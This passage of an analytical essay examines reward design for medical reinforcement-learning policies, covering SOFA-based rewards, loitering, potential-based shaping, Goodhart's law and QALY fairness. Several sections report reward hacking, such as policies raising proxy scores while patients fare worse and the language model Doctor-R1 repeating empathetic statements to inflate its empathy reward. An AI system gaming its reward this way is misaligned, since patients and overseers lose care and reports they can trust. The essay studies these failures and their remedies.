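People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce many extra beats. In the 1980s, doctors commonly prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested two of them, encainide and flecainide, and randomised only patients whose extra beats had already responded to a drug. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but they could also trigger fatal rhythms.

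Something similar happened in septic shock, in which the body produces too much nitric oxide, which relaxes blood vessels and lowers blood pressure. The drug 546C88 blocks the enzyme that makes nitric oxide. It raised patients' blood pressure and let doctors reduce vasopressors. López and colleagues reported in 2004 that, in a trial of 797 patients, 59% of those on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 49% on placebo.

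The wrong reward could have led a policy to favour these drugs despite their failure. A reward for fewer extra heartbeats would have favoured encainide and flecainide. A SOFA-based reward would probably have favoured 546C88, because patients on lower doses of vasopressors get lower SOFA scores.

### Treatments that count towards the score

SOFA measures both how badly an organ is working and how much support it is getting. In the original score, a patient with low blood pressure and no vasopressor gets 1 point for circulation. If a doctor gives her noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, she gets 3 or 4 points, even if her blood pressure returns to normal. This makes sense for describing patients, since those who need noradrenaline are usually sicker. But a sepsis policy chooses the dose, so it can take 2 or 3 points off the score at once by stopping the drug. Under Lin and colleagues' formula,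 that earns a reward of up to 0.375, and only the lactate term and the penalty for death discourage it.

SOFA-2 extends this to the kidneys. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* explains that patients on dialysis now get the maximum kidney score of 4 points, although hospitals differ in when they start dialysis. A policy that controlled dialysis and learned from SOFA-2 would lose reward for starting treatment and could gain by postponing it. The revision also counts high-flow nasal oxygen and ventilation through a mask as advanced breathing support, accepts a fingertip oxygen reading when there is no blood sample, and adjusts urine output for body weight.

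Those changes bring the score closer to current practice, and *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension* notes that SOFA-2's designers aligned the new thresholds with the risk of death. The designers had too little data to add scores for the gut and the immune system, so training a policy on SOFA-2 still doesn't directly reward it for protecting either.

The brain component has a related weakness, because sedatives lower a patient's result on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades how she opens her eyes, speaks and moves. De Grooth and colleagues suggest that trials could leave the component out where staff cannot measure it reliably. But in the study of daily SOFA-2 scores, the component was the strongest predictor of death. That study favours keeping it and using the last value from before sedation. Using that value would also stop a policy from improving the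 score just by reducing sedatives.

### Paying for progress without paying for delay

Even a score that treatment cannot distort can cause trouble if the reward adds it up in the wrong way. Suppose a designer gives 15 points when a patient leaves intensive care and, to provide some feedback before then, 1 point for every step with stable vital signs. At a discount factor of 0.99, keeping her stable forever is worth

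1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

This is far more than the 15 points for discharge. The rewards for stable steps add up to more than the discharge reward after only seventeen steps, which is less than three days with a review every four hours. A policy that controls when patients leave would therefore keep them in intensive care as long as it could, which Xu and colleagues call loitering.

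Ng, Harada and Russell found a remedy in 1999, called *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), which is higher the healthier the patient is. The extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ is

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

If a patient's potential rises from 4 to 10, the step earns 0.99 × 10 − 4, or 5.9 points. Each further step at 10 earns 0.99 × 10 − 10, which is −0.1, so there is nothing to gain from keeping her there. Over a course of *T* steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the two ends:

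total extra reward = γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the designer sets the potential to zero when the course ends, the only term left from shaping in the return is the first state's potential, which no treatment decision can change. The score therefore helps the system learn faster without changing which policy has the highest return.

Zhang and colleagues' reward comes close to this form. It leaves out γ, so an early improvement adds slightly more to the return than an equal deterioration later subtracts, but the difference is tiny compared with the 50 points for survival. Lin and colleagues' lactate term departs further from this form. A sudden rise of 4 units subtracts 2.0 points, because tanh caps the penalty, while four separate falls of 1 unit add 6.1. The patient's lactate ends where it started, but the return is about 4 points higher than if it had never changed.

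The liver reward has the opposite problem. A rise in MELD from 15 to 20 subtracts 4.2 points, and the fall back to 15 adds 3.1. Each such swing lowers the total reward by about 1 point, as much as a death on the list, even though the patient ends up no sicker. The policy can avoid these losses only by transplanting the patient or removing her from the list, so the reward favours doing one of these early for patients whose scores fluctuate.

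### medR and the case for mortality as a judge

With medR, Xu and colleagues take death out of the reward altogether, rejecting the assumption in standard shaping that a main reward, such as survival, already defines the goal. They borrow a distinction from evolutionary accounts of learning between *reward*, the internal signal an animal learns from, and *fitness*, the external measure of how well it does. A hungry animal learns from the taste of food, but its fitness depends on whether it survives and reproduces. For a learner with limited abilities and data, the best reward may differ from fitness. Xu and colleagues conclude that a policy should learn from physiology, and that developers should use mortality to judge the reward.

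They add that a reward should depend only on what doctors could know at the time. The survival reward they use for comparison counts only deaths before discharge from intensive care. They argue that a policy penalised for a death 60 days later might learn that stabilising patients and sending them home is a mistake. This is a reasonable worry about noise, but some late deaths result from early treatment. If too little fluid destroys a patient's kidneys and she dies of the complications two months later, a reward that stops at discharge will count her care as a success.

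medR uses a large language model to write the reward. The model first picks about seven measurements that matter for the disease, and clinicians check the choice. It then writes 20 candidate reward functions in the form

*r* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) − λ × (treatment dose)

The potential Φ rises as the measurements approach healthy values, gives older measurements less weight, and shrinks over the stay to discourage needlessly long stays. The number λ sets the penalty for treatment. To prevent reward hacking, Xu and colleagues instructed the model to avoid measurements that closely follow the treatment. The model nevertheless selected SOFA for all three diseases they studied, including sepsis, where the policy sets the vasopressor dose.

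To select a reward, medR calculates each candidate's total for recorded patients and checks three correlations. The total should rise with survival and stable SOFA scores, fall with the age of the measurements, and rise with improvement achieved at low doses. As printed, the formula for stable SOFA is flawed because it gives credit for each step at which the score is within 2 points of its starting value, so a patient who improves from 11 to 3 loses credit just as if she had deteriorated.

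Xu and colleagues tested medR on fluids and vasopressors for 7,501 patients with sepsis, ventilator settings for 2,168 patients, and dialysis intensity for 857. They compared it with an outcome reward like the AI Clinician's, a process reward based on physiological changes, and a combination of the two. The process reward used SOFA for sepsis and an estimate of kidney function for dialysis.

They scored the policies with *weighted importance sampling*, a form of off-policy evaluation that reweights recorded patients. Higher scores, meaning those closer to zero, are better:

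| Source of decisions | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | −54.50 | −56.94 | −87.61 |
| Outcome reward | −45.34 | −31.06 | −34.95 |
| Process reward | −13.12 | −24.97 | −38.97 |
| Combined reward | −17.73 | −24.30 | −35.57 |
| medR (with GPT-4) | −12.37 | −18.96 | −34.73 |

medR has the best score in every column of this table, but its lead is convincing only for ventilation. In sepsis, its 95% interval overlaps with that of the simple SOFA reward. In dialysis, medR's interval runs from −52.7 to −16.5, which includes the estimates for all the other rewards.

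The larger problem is that these scores estimate return under a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which had played no part in the training. Xu and colleagues used this reward to compare all the policies on one scale. Mortality was meant to be the standard, but it plays no direct part in the comparison, so the table doesn't show how many patients would live under each policy. The policy trained on survival may have scored badly in sepsis because it made poor decisions, or because it was trained for an outcome that the scoring reward didn't measure.

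Xu and colleagues also compared the policies' decisions with those of doctors whose patients survived. In sepsis, the survival-trained policy chose the same combination of drugs as the doctors 25.4% of the time, and medR did so 27.7% of the time. Xu and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that training on survival rewards good luck as well as good treatment. A gap of about two percentage points is weak evidence for this, especially since both policies disagreed with the doctors nearly three-quarters of the time.

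The evidence that combined rewards cause loitering is also indirect. Combined rewards correlated well with survival but poorly with efficient treatment, which Xu and colleagues take to mean that a policy could earn reward by keeping patients stable without improving their condition. But they calculated these correlations from patients treated by doctors, so they did not observe a learned policy loitering.

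Their sample sepsis reward has a more serious problem. Its potential is never above 1 and halves every 48 hours, and the records cover up to 72 hours in hourly steps. Because of the cancellation described above, treatment can influence the potential's contribution only through the final state. At hour 72, even a patient in perfect condition adds only 0.99⁷² × 0.5^(72/48), or 0.17 points, while one hour on the highest vasopressor dose subtracts 0.25. A policy that maximised this reward would almost never give a high dose, however low the patient's blood pressure.

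The sample also has no penalty for death. A patient who dies at hour 24 with a potential of 0.4 before the time reduction receives 0.22 points for her final state, more than the 0.17 for a patient who is perfectly well at hour 72. The learning method that Xu and colleagues used keeps policies close to what doctors did, which probably prevents the worst consequences.

Checking the reward against mortality in the records would not reveal the problem with doses. Doctors give the most vasopressor to the patients who are most likely to die, so subtracting points for high doses makes the total score match survival more closely. The sample reward could pass this check because of the same penalty that discourages a treatment the sickest patients need.

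## What optimisation does to a metric

In hospital records, low vasopressor doses correlate with survival, but the correlation can disappear once a policy chooses the doses. The third premise of the case for QALYs is that they do not have this problem and still track benefit when a policy maximises them. *Goodhart's law* predicts the opposite and is popularly stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975.

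Goodhart's law covers several failures that need different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) list four forms. In the regressional form, a search for high scores selects for errors in the score. In the extremal form, the search leads to conditions in which nobody has checked the score. In the causal form, it changes the score without changing anyone's health. In the adversarial form, other people manipulate the metric for their own ends.

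### Selecting for error

Suppose a developer has many candidate policies and estimates how many QALYs per patient each would add compared with current care. Each estimate *P* is the true gain *T* plus an error *E*. Assume *T* and *E* are independent and normally distributed, with means of zero and variances σ_T² and σ_E². The developer wants to know what true gain to expect from a policy whose estimated gain is *p*.

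Write the true gain as *T* = *kP* + *U*, and choose *k* so that the remainder *U* is uncorrelated with the score. Because the error is independent of the true gain, the covariance of *T* and *P* is σ_T², and the variance of *P* is σ_T² + σ_E². The right *k* is the first divided by the second. With normal distributions, uncorrelated quantities are also independent, so the score carries no information about *U*, which averages zero. This leaves

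E[*T* | *P* = *p*] = *p* × σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²)

If the errors and the true gains have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of the true gains, only a fifth of the apparent gain is real.

Suppose both standard deviations are 0.1 QALYs. The best of 100 candidates will typically score about 0.35 with a true gain of about 0.18, and the best of 10,000 will score about 0.54 with a true gain of about 0.27. The wider search increases the overestimate, but patients still do better. If this were the only problem, the developer could halve the advertised benefit and still use the policy.

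The result depends on very large errors being rare. Suppose a coding mistake also makes 1% of the estimates one QALY too high. A candidate that scores 0.3 still has an expected gain of 0.15, but one that scores 1.0 almost certainly owes its score to the mistake, and its expected gain is about zero. Among 10,000 candidates, the top scorer will be one of the hundred or so with the mistake. Its expected gain is about 0.18, so searching 10,000 candidates achieves no more than searching 100 with sound estimates.

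### Beyond the patients in the records

A score that is accurate for every patient in the records can still be wrong for patients treated under a new policy. Among people whom doctors treat for high blood pressure, lower readings are associated with fewer strokes. A policy rewarded for every point of reduction will keep lowering blood pressure past a healthy level, until patients faint when they stand up. Doctors avoid readings that low, so few appear in the records, and collecting more records from the same doctors would not help much.

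*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process in language models. Early in training, answers that earn a high reward tend to be good. Strong optimisation then moves the model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the data the reward was based on, and superficial features largely determine how those answers score.

Quality weights have gaps of this kind too, because most EQ-5D states get their weights from a regression rather than from interviews. If the regression overvalues an unusual combination of problems, an economist averaging over a trial will barely notice. But a policy could learn to favour whichever treatment leaves patients with that combination.

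### Changing the reading but not the patient

Some actions raise a score without changing the patient's health. A policy that controlled when dialysis patients filled in the EQ-5D might raise their recorded quality weights by scheduling the questionnaire on days without treatment. A policy that ordered blood tests could raise a score by stopping testing after a good result, if the record carries the last result forward.

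A mild case occurred early in the training of *Doctor-R1* (2025), a language model that interviews patients. Its reward included an empathy score, and the model sometimes raised that score by repeating empathetic statements while giving little information. Its developers found such cases by reading roughly 50 high-reward conversations a day. They also capped the total reward for conversations that were safe and empathetic but poorly reasoned.

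When a policy can alter its score directly, such as by choosing when to measure, the score can stop tracking health from the first step of training, whereas a reward for lower blood pressure improves health until the readings get too low. Someone outside the policy's control should decide when to measure, or the score should exclude anything the policy can alter directly. This is harder when the treatment acts on the body, as with the drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats but increased deaths.

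### When a proxy cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked whether a proxy could be safe no matter how a system optimises it. They call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. They proved that when policies can choose treatments at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if it gives every policy the same value and is therefore useless.

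As a simple case, suppose a hospital can randomise patients between whole policies. The proxy is ventilator-free days, the goal is QALYs, and the same policies are best and worst on both. On a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 100, policy X scores 60 for ventilator-free days and 40 for QALYs. If half the patients get the best policy and half get the worst, this mixture scores 50 on both measures, so it ranks below X on ventilator-free days and above X on QALYs. The same construction works for any policy whose two scores differ. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for the set of policies that come close to the proxy's maximum, so considering only high-scoring policies doesn't avoid the problem.

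Choosing from a short list of policies is safer. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of policies that differ in the care they lead to, some informative proxy is unhackable even though it doesn't match the true ranking exactly. Their example of a cleaning robot can be adapted to symptoms. Suppose relief from pain, breathlessness and nausea are each worth one point to a patient. A metric that counts only pain and breathlessness treats some unequal drugs as equal but never ranks two drugs in the wrong order. A metric that counts only pain ranks a drug that relieves pain above one that relieves both of the other symptoms. In this example, a metric can safely omit symptoms if their combined value is no greater than that of any single symptom it counts.

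This helps to explain why a metric can work for an agency comparing three drugs and fail as a reward. But no metric ranks every possible policy exactly by patients' welfare. The theorem therefore refutes the strictest form of the third premise but gives no reason to prefer another metric to QALYs. Skalse and colleagues also caution that a hackable proxy need not be hacked in practice. There may be no training run that would find the policies the proxy ranks wrongly.

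### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Designers often make the mistake of rewarding a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves, with a constructed example, that doing this even slightly can lead to the worst possible policy.

The paper's example has three states, illustrated here with a transplant clinic (the clinical details and numbers are invented). The clinic earns nothing while it waits for a suitable donor, who has a 1% chance of appearing each week. When a donor appears, a patient goes through a week of unpleasant preparation, worth −1. A successful transplant the next week is worth 20, and the clinic then goes back to waiting. A full cycle takes about 102 weeks and earns 19 points, or 0.19 a week. The clinic can also keep the patient in preparation indefinitely.

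Suppose a designer notices that patients in preparation usually do well soon afterwards, and gives each week of preparation +1 instead of −1. Completing the cycle then earns 21 points in 102 weeks, or 0.21 a week, while endless preparation earns 1 a week. The best policy under this reward never performs the transplant, and its true reward averages −1 a week, the lowest possible.

By the theorem, this outcome follows if the final goal is valuable enough and opportunities to reach it are rare enough, however small the share of a state's future value that leaks into its reward. The theorem covers only this three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some useful but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. Intensive care fits that description, since a patient recovers once but can have stable vital signs for weeks.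 Xu and colleagues designed medR partly to avoid the resulting loitering.

QALYs are less exposed to this problem than organ-failure scores because they reward time in good health, which patients want for its own sake. The problem returns if a designer tries to speed up learning by adding points for reaching a blood-pressure target, unless the points take the potential-based form that cancels out over a patient's course. Rewards learned from people's choices can have the same problem. A doctor chooses dialysis for what it makes possible later, but Marklund and colleagues show that a standard learning method can attribute this later value to the dialysis itself.

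### Insulin on a budget

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran some of the first systematic experiments on reward hacking. They tested nine proxies in four simulated settings and varied the size of the policy's neural network. With five of the proxies, larger networks led to a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the true reward fell abruptly. Most of the proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, so a positive correlation did not prevent hacking.

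The medical setting was a simulator of type 1 diabetes in which the policy read a glucose sensor every five minutes and decided how much insulin to give. Pan and colleagues used a measure of health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, reasoning that a poorer patient might want the cheapest plan. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. At $0.32 a unit for insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, the larger networks' treatment cost more overall. This counts as reward hacking only if the patient cares more about the bill than about safety, and most patients would presumably prefer the larger networks' treatment.

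Later researchers reversed the roles. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, made cost the proxy and health the true reward. They define hacking by comparison with a *base policy*, which for a hospital would be current practice. A reward qualifies as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs if a policy that optimises the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the base policy. They trained each kind of policy five times and reported the median:

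| Policy | True reward, in thousands (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on cost alone | −599.0 |
| Trained on cost, with a penalty for unusual doses | −74.8 |
| Trained on cost, with a penalty for unusual doses and glucose levels | −47.6 |
| Trained on health directly | −43.4 |

The policy trained on cost alone is a clear case of reward hacking. Cost correlated with health under the base policy, but optimising it made health about eight times worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same pattern in this simulator, with a proxy that covers hospital visits as well as insulin. Few designers would reward low spending alone, but net monetary benefit approaches that reward as the threshold for a QALY falls towards zero.

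### Two failures with other causes

A policy can recommend bad treatment even when its reward is sound. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and the records of 20,090 intensive-care admissions. They looked for patients for whom the policy recommended surprisingly aggressive treatment or its model of disease predicted surprisingly good outcomes. For each patient, they simulated five clinical courses and compared them with the medical notes.

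One woman was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, and her doctors had almost stopped giving her fluids and vasopressors. The policy recommended restarting both at higher doses. In two of the five simulations she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, and in most she left while still on them. Normally, doctors wean patients off these drugs and then monitor them before they leave. A second patient, who had lung cancer, died of respiratory failure in reality but survived for at least 90 days in all five simulations.

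The reward in this system was survival at 90 days, which is close to what everyone wanted, so these were not cases of a hacked proxy. Ji and colleagues attribute them partly to the way the records were prepared, which biased the model towards discharge, and suspect that small samples explain the high doses. Doctors had chosen the policy's preferred treatment in only six of the 632 times that patients were in the same state as the woman after her bypass. If a treatment's true survival rate is 85%, there is a 38% chance that all six patients survive and it looks perfect. With five such rarely used treatments, the chance that at least one looks perfect is 91%. The search probably favoured treatments whose benefits were overestimated, so the error was in those estimates rather than in the metric.

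*Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward* (Lee and Liu, 2026) reports a result that looks more like Goodhart's law. The simulation covers 200 patients and three antibiotics over 30 days. The reward function credits clearing bacteria and penalises resistance, cost and adverse effects. Lee and Liu trained policies with resistance penalties of 0.2, 1.5 and 3.5. The policy with the heaviest penalty almost stopped using the broad-spectrum drug, yet it ended with more resistance and fewer cures than the other two. It still did better on both measures than random prescribing and two simple rules.

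Lee and Liu suggest that severe infections cleared slowly without the strong drug, which gave resistant bacteria more time to spread. That may explain how resistance rose, but it doesn't explain why training settled on such a policy when the reward penalised resistance directly. Let *R* be a policy's total resistance penalty before weighting, and *C* the rest of its return. If policy 1 is the best possible at a weight of 0.2 and policy 2 is the best possible at 3.5, then

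*C*₁ − 0.2*R*₁ ≥ *C*₂ − 0.2*R*₂

*C*₂ − 3.5*R*₂ ≥ *C*₁ − 3.5*R*₁

Adding the two lines gives *R*₁ ≥ *R*₂, so with perfect learning a heavier penalty can never increase the total it applies to. Lee and Liu measured resistance on the last day, while the penalty adds up the square of the ward's average each day, so a small reversal is possible even with perfect learning. But poor learning is more likely to explain the reversal, and since they trained only one policy at each setting, another run might have come out differently.

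The same simulation gives a better example of a misleading proxy. Lee and Liu's main policy, trained with a penalty of 0.4, chose the broad-spectrum drug 57% of the time, compared with 34% under random prescribing. Yet it ended with less resistance (48% against 63%) and more cures (48% against 33%). A hospital that judged prescribers by how rarely they chose broad-spectrum drugs would have wrongly ranked random prescribing above the policy. However, the ward is entirely simulated, and its broad-spectrum drug is also the most effective one against the ward's resistant bacteria.

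### Staying close to what doctors do

A defender of QALYs can accept all this and still argue that a metric correlated with health remains useful unless it is optimised too hard. The evidence largely supports this. When errors are normally distributed, part of every apparent gain is real. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies caused no harm even with the largest networks. In one of their video-game tests, the true reward rose with the proxy early in training and fell only later. The third premise is therefore more plausible in a weaker form, in which QALYs track benefit for policies that do not depart too far from current care.

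Laidlaw and colleagues made this idea precise. Let *r* be the correlation between proxy and true reward under current practice, and measure gains over current practice in standard deviations. They proved that

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

The term χ² measures how far the policy's patients differ from current patients in the conditions they pass through and the treatments they get. It grows quickly as conditions that are rare among current patients become common among the policy's patients. If current patients have dangerously high glucose 1% of the time and the policy's patients have it 2% of the time, that difference alone gives a χ² of about 0.01. If the policy's patients have it 10% of the time, χ² is about 0.82.

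With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 0.4, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125 if χ² is 0.25. If χ² is 1, the lower limit is −0.25, so patients might be worse off. The guarantee also requires that the policy never lead to a combination of condition and treatment that current practice never produces. A developer can use the formula during training by subtracting from the proxy reward a penalty for distance from current practice.

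The effect of the penalty depends on what the distance covers. In the glucose simulator, a penalty for unusual doses alone failed to improve on the base policy, while one that also covered glucose levels succeeded. This is because the policy makes 288 decisions a day, and giving slightly too little insulin each time looks like normal practice dose by dose but leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

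The successful penalty recovered about 86% of the improvement that training on health directly would have produced. In a simulated pandemic, where the policy set lockdown levels and the proxy left out the political harm they caused, the best penalty recovered only about 21%. Both figures are higher than a hospital could expect, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which a hospital could not do. The method also misses improvements that would require large changes to current care. If nearly all doctors underdose a drug, a policy that stays close to their practice will underdose it too.

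Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more pessimistic approach. They consider every reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy under current practice, and train the policy to do as well as possible on the worst of them. This gives a slightly tighter guarantee:

true gain ≥ *r* × proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × (χ² − proxy gain²))

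With the numbers above, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.125 to 0.14 when χ² is 0.25. Across five settings, including the glucose simulator, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, with competitive true rewards. The better worst-case results are partly expected, because they trained for the worst case. More usefully, they found that policies trained by the earlier method sometimes still reached situations that the base policy never produced, because the network estimating the distance had too little training.

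Nothing in the data limits how bad the reward could be in such situations, so a fully pessimistic policy avoids them even if they would be good for patients. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be too cautious, and they reduce the problem by considering only rewards built from known features. This works less well if the true reward depends on something else.

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizers* (2016) limit the search more simply. The policy picks at random from the best-scoring tenth of the treatments doctors would give a similar patient. No treatment can then become more than ten times as likely as it was under the doctors, so a dangerous dose that doctors rarely give stays fairly rare. But the patient often gets a treatment that scores lower than the best one available.

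### Fixed limits and early stopping

Hard constraints remove options altogether. A hospital might cap the vasopressor dose or forbid discharge until a patient has been off vasopressors for a day. Such rules work well against dangers that someone has foreseen, and a doctor can read and criticise them. They do the most harm to unusual patients, such as a man in severe shock who needs more than the cap allows. Laidlaw and colleagues also point out that someone still has the difficult task of choosing the constraints and setting their levels. The search can still find any loophole that the permitted treatments leave open.

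*Early stopping* ends training before the proxy reaches its maximum. It suits cases like Pan and colleagues' video game, where the true reward rises and then falls, but it gives up any real gains that further training would have brought. Knowing when to stop is difficult. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies without seeing the true reward, by measuring how far each policy's actions differed from those of a trusted policy. They tested three detectors on five traffic and pandemic tasks. Each detector did well on some tasks, but on at least one it had less than a 60% chance of rating a harmful policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one (guessing would give 50%).

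A developer who can observe the true outcome can stop training when it begins to fall. Observing the outcome takes minutes in a simulator, but it may take years for a policy meant to add years of healthy life, and training on recorded data produces no new patients to observe.

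## Age, disability and fairness between patients

Even a policy that truly increases total health can help some patients at the expense of others. The fourth premise of the case for QALYs is that summing across patients is fair, because a QALY counts the same whoever gains it. How much this premise matters depends on whether the patients are competing for something.

### Choosing for one patient and choosing between patients

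Giving one sepsis patient a vasopressor doesn't normally leave less for others. If nothing is scarce and a policy can treat each kind of patient differently, the policy with the highest total on the health metric is also the best one for each kind of patient. One patient then loses for another's gain only if the two look identical in the record. But an intensive-care bed or a donated liver given to one patient is unavailable to another.

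The philosopher John Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, accepted QALYs for choosing between treatments for the same patient but rejected them for choosing between patients. A woman who prefers one healthy year to three years of severe discomfort need not think that a stranger's healthy year should come before her own three uncomfortable ones.

Harris imagined seven people who will all die without treatment. Treatment would give six of them one year each. The seventh, George, would gain seven years from an operation that costs as much as treating five of the others. Treating George would produce seven QALYs, compared with five from treating the five others. Each of the six might well prefer seven years to one for themselves without agreeing that George should live and they should die.

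Including cost in the training target can also turn a decision about one patient into a decision between patients. For example, a policy that maximises net monetary benefit may withhold a treatment because of its cost.

### One bed and three patients

Suppose three people with severe pneumonia need the last intensive-care bed (all figures are invented). Each will die without it and recover with it. Ruth is 50, has no disability, and would live another 20 years at a quality weight of 0.9. Joan is also 50 and would live another 20 years, but she has used a wheelchair since an accident at age 20, and her quality weight is 0.6. Walter is 75 and would live another ten years at 0.9.

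The bed would give Ruth 18 QALYs, Joan 12 and Walter 9. A policy that allocates beds by QALYs gained therefore ranks Joan below Ruth, even though the treatment works equally well for both and restores each woman to the life she had before. Joan would have to gain more than 30 years of life to rank above Ruth. If the hospital could also cure Joan's paralysis, saving her life would be worth 18 QALYs, so she has lower priority for treatment of one condition because another has no cure.

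Using patients' own weights, which are often higher than the public's, would narrow the gap. At a weight of 0.75, Joan would gain 15 QALYs but still rank below Ruth.

The low weight can also harm Joan when nobody else needs the treatment. Suppose she later gets cancer, and chemotherapy would give her six more months but its side effects would take away 0.35 QALYs. The policy would recommend chemotherapy to Ruth, for whom the extra time is worth 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45 QALYs, but advise Joan against it, because for her the time is worth only 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30. If 0.6 is Joan's own valuation of her life, that may be good advice. If it came from a public survey and she would say 0.75, the extra time is worth 0.375 QALYs and the advice is wrong. So Harris's distinction doesn't fully protect disabled patients, even in decisions about one person.

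### Double jeopardy and the replies

Harris called Joan's predicament *double jeopardy*. An accident has already reduced her quality of life, and the QALY rule then counts that reduction against saving her. Harris argued that the rule gives Joan's wish to go on living less weight than Ruth's, even if both want it equally. He would instead save as many lives as possible, counting each life as one. He also called QALYs ageist, because saving a younger person usually yields more years.

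A rule that favours younger patients might treat everyone alike over a whole life, since it would have favoured Walter when he was 50. That is an answer to the complaint about age, but not to the complaint about disability, because Joan has no period ahead of her in which the rule will favour her over Ruth.

Defenders of QALYs reply that the rule compares benefits, not the worth of people. A doctor who gives a scarce drug to the patient it will help most is not insulting the others. This is persuasive when the drug works better in one patient, but less so for Ruth and Joan, whose benefits differ only because the metric values a year of Joan's life less. Others object that Harris's alternative, counting lives, gives someone who would survive for an hour in agony the same claim as someone with 70 good years ahead. Harris allowed that a few more hours or days may not be worth having, but wanted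 the patient to decide.

Singer, McKie and colleagues, in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation*, answered Harris using John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose a rule before they know who they will be. Someone with an equal chance of being Ruth or Joan has a 50% chance of getting the bed under either the QALY rule or a coin toss. But she would gain an average of 9 QALYs (0.5 × 18) under the QALY rule and 7.5 (0.25 × 18 + 0.25 × 12) under the coin toss. If she cares only about her own interests, she should choose the QALY rule.

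In *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance*, Harris (1995) rejected this defence and also argued that random selection makes everyone eligible for rescue, whereas QALYs make only half the population eligible. McKie, Kuhse and colleagues replied in *Another peep behind the veil* that a 100% chance of a 50% chance is still only a 50% chance.

McKie and colleagues' arithmetic is correct, but the person behind the veil prefers the QALY rule only if she already values her possible futures in QALYs. If she cared only about surviving, she would be indifferent between the rule and the coin toss. She might also accept some loss to avoid living under a rule that ranks disabled people lower, a preference that QALYs would not measure.

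### Every ranking has an unwelcome result

Beckstead and Ord, in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, defend QALYs by arguing that the alternatives have serious faults too. In their example, Alice and Beth are both 20 and will die without treatment, but the hospital can treat only one of them:

- X gives Alice 45 years, but leaves her blind.
- Y gives Beth 60 years, but leaves her blind.
- Z gives Beth 35 years in full health, which she prefers to Y.

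Choosing X over Y would favour the smaller of two similar benefits. Choosing Y over Z would override Beth's wishes without helping anyone. Choosing Z over X would favour Beth, who gains fewer years, only because Alice would be blind. Anyone who wants to avoid all three results has to prefer Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, so their preferences would be circular.

A policy that assigns each option a fixed number cannot rank options in a circle, so it must lead to one of the other results. With a weight of 0.5 for blindness, X is worth 22.5 QALYs, Y 30 and Z 35. The QALY rule therefore leads to the third result, favouring Beth's 35 healthy years over Alice's 45 years with blindness.

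A hospital might try to avoid this problem by letting each patient name her preferred treatment and then saving whoever would gain more years from her choice. If only X and Y exist, the hospital saves Beth, who would gain 60 years to Alice's 45. If Z then becomes available, Beth prefers it but would gain only 35 years from it, so the hospital saves Alice instead. Beth would die because a treatment she liked better had become available. Beckstead and Ord consider a different rule, under which the patient who could gain the most years gets the right to treatment and then chooses which one to have. If a doctor following that rule is about to give Beth Z and the vial of Y breaks, the doctor must treat Alice instead, even though nobody was going to use Y. Beckstead and Ord show that lotteries have similar problems.

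*Bursting Bubbles?* replies that the circle comes from a conflict between patients' preferences and any other way of ranking treatments, so QALYs don't remove it. If Beth, unlike most people, preferred 60 blind years to 35 healthy ones, a rule with standard weights would still choose Z and override her wishes. Beckstead and Ord's argument makes QALYs look better compared with the alternatives, but it doesn't make the result fair to Alice or Joan.

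### Other ways to count

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses whether drugs are worth their prices, reports the *equal value of life years gained* alongside QALYs. This measure gives every added year the same weight, about 0.85, whichever patient gains it. By this measure Ruth and Joan each gain 17, so the hospital needs some other way to choose between them.

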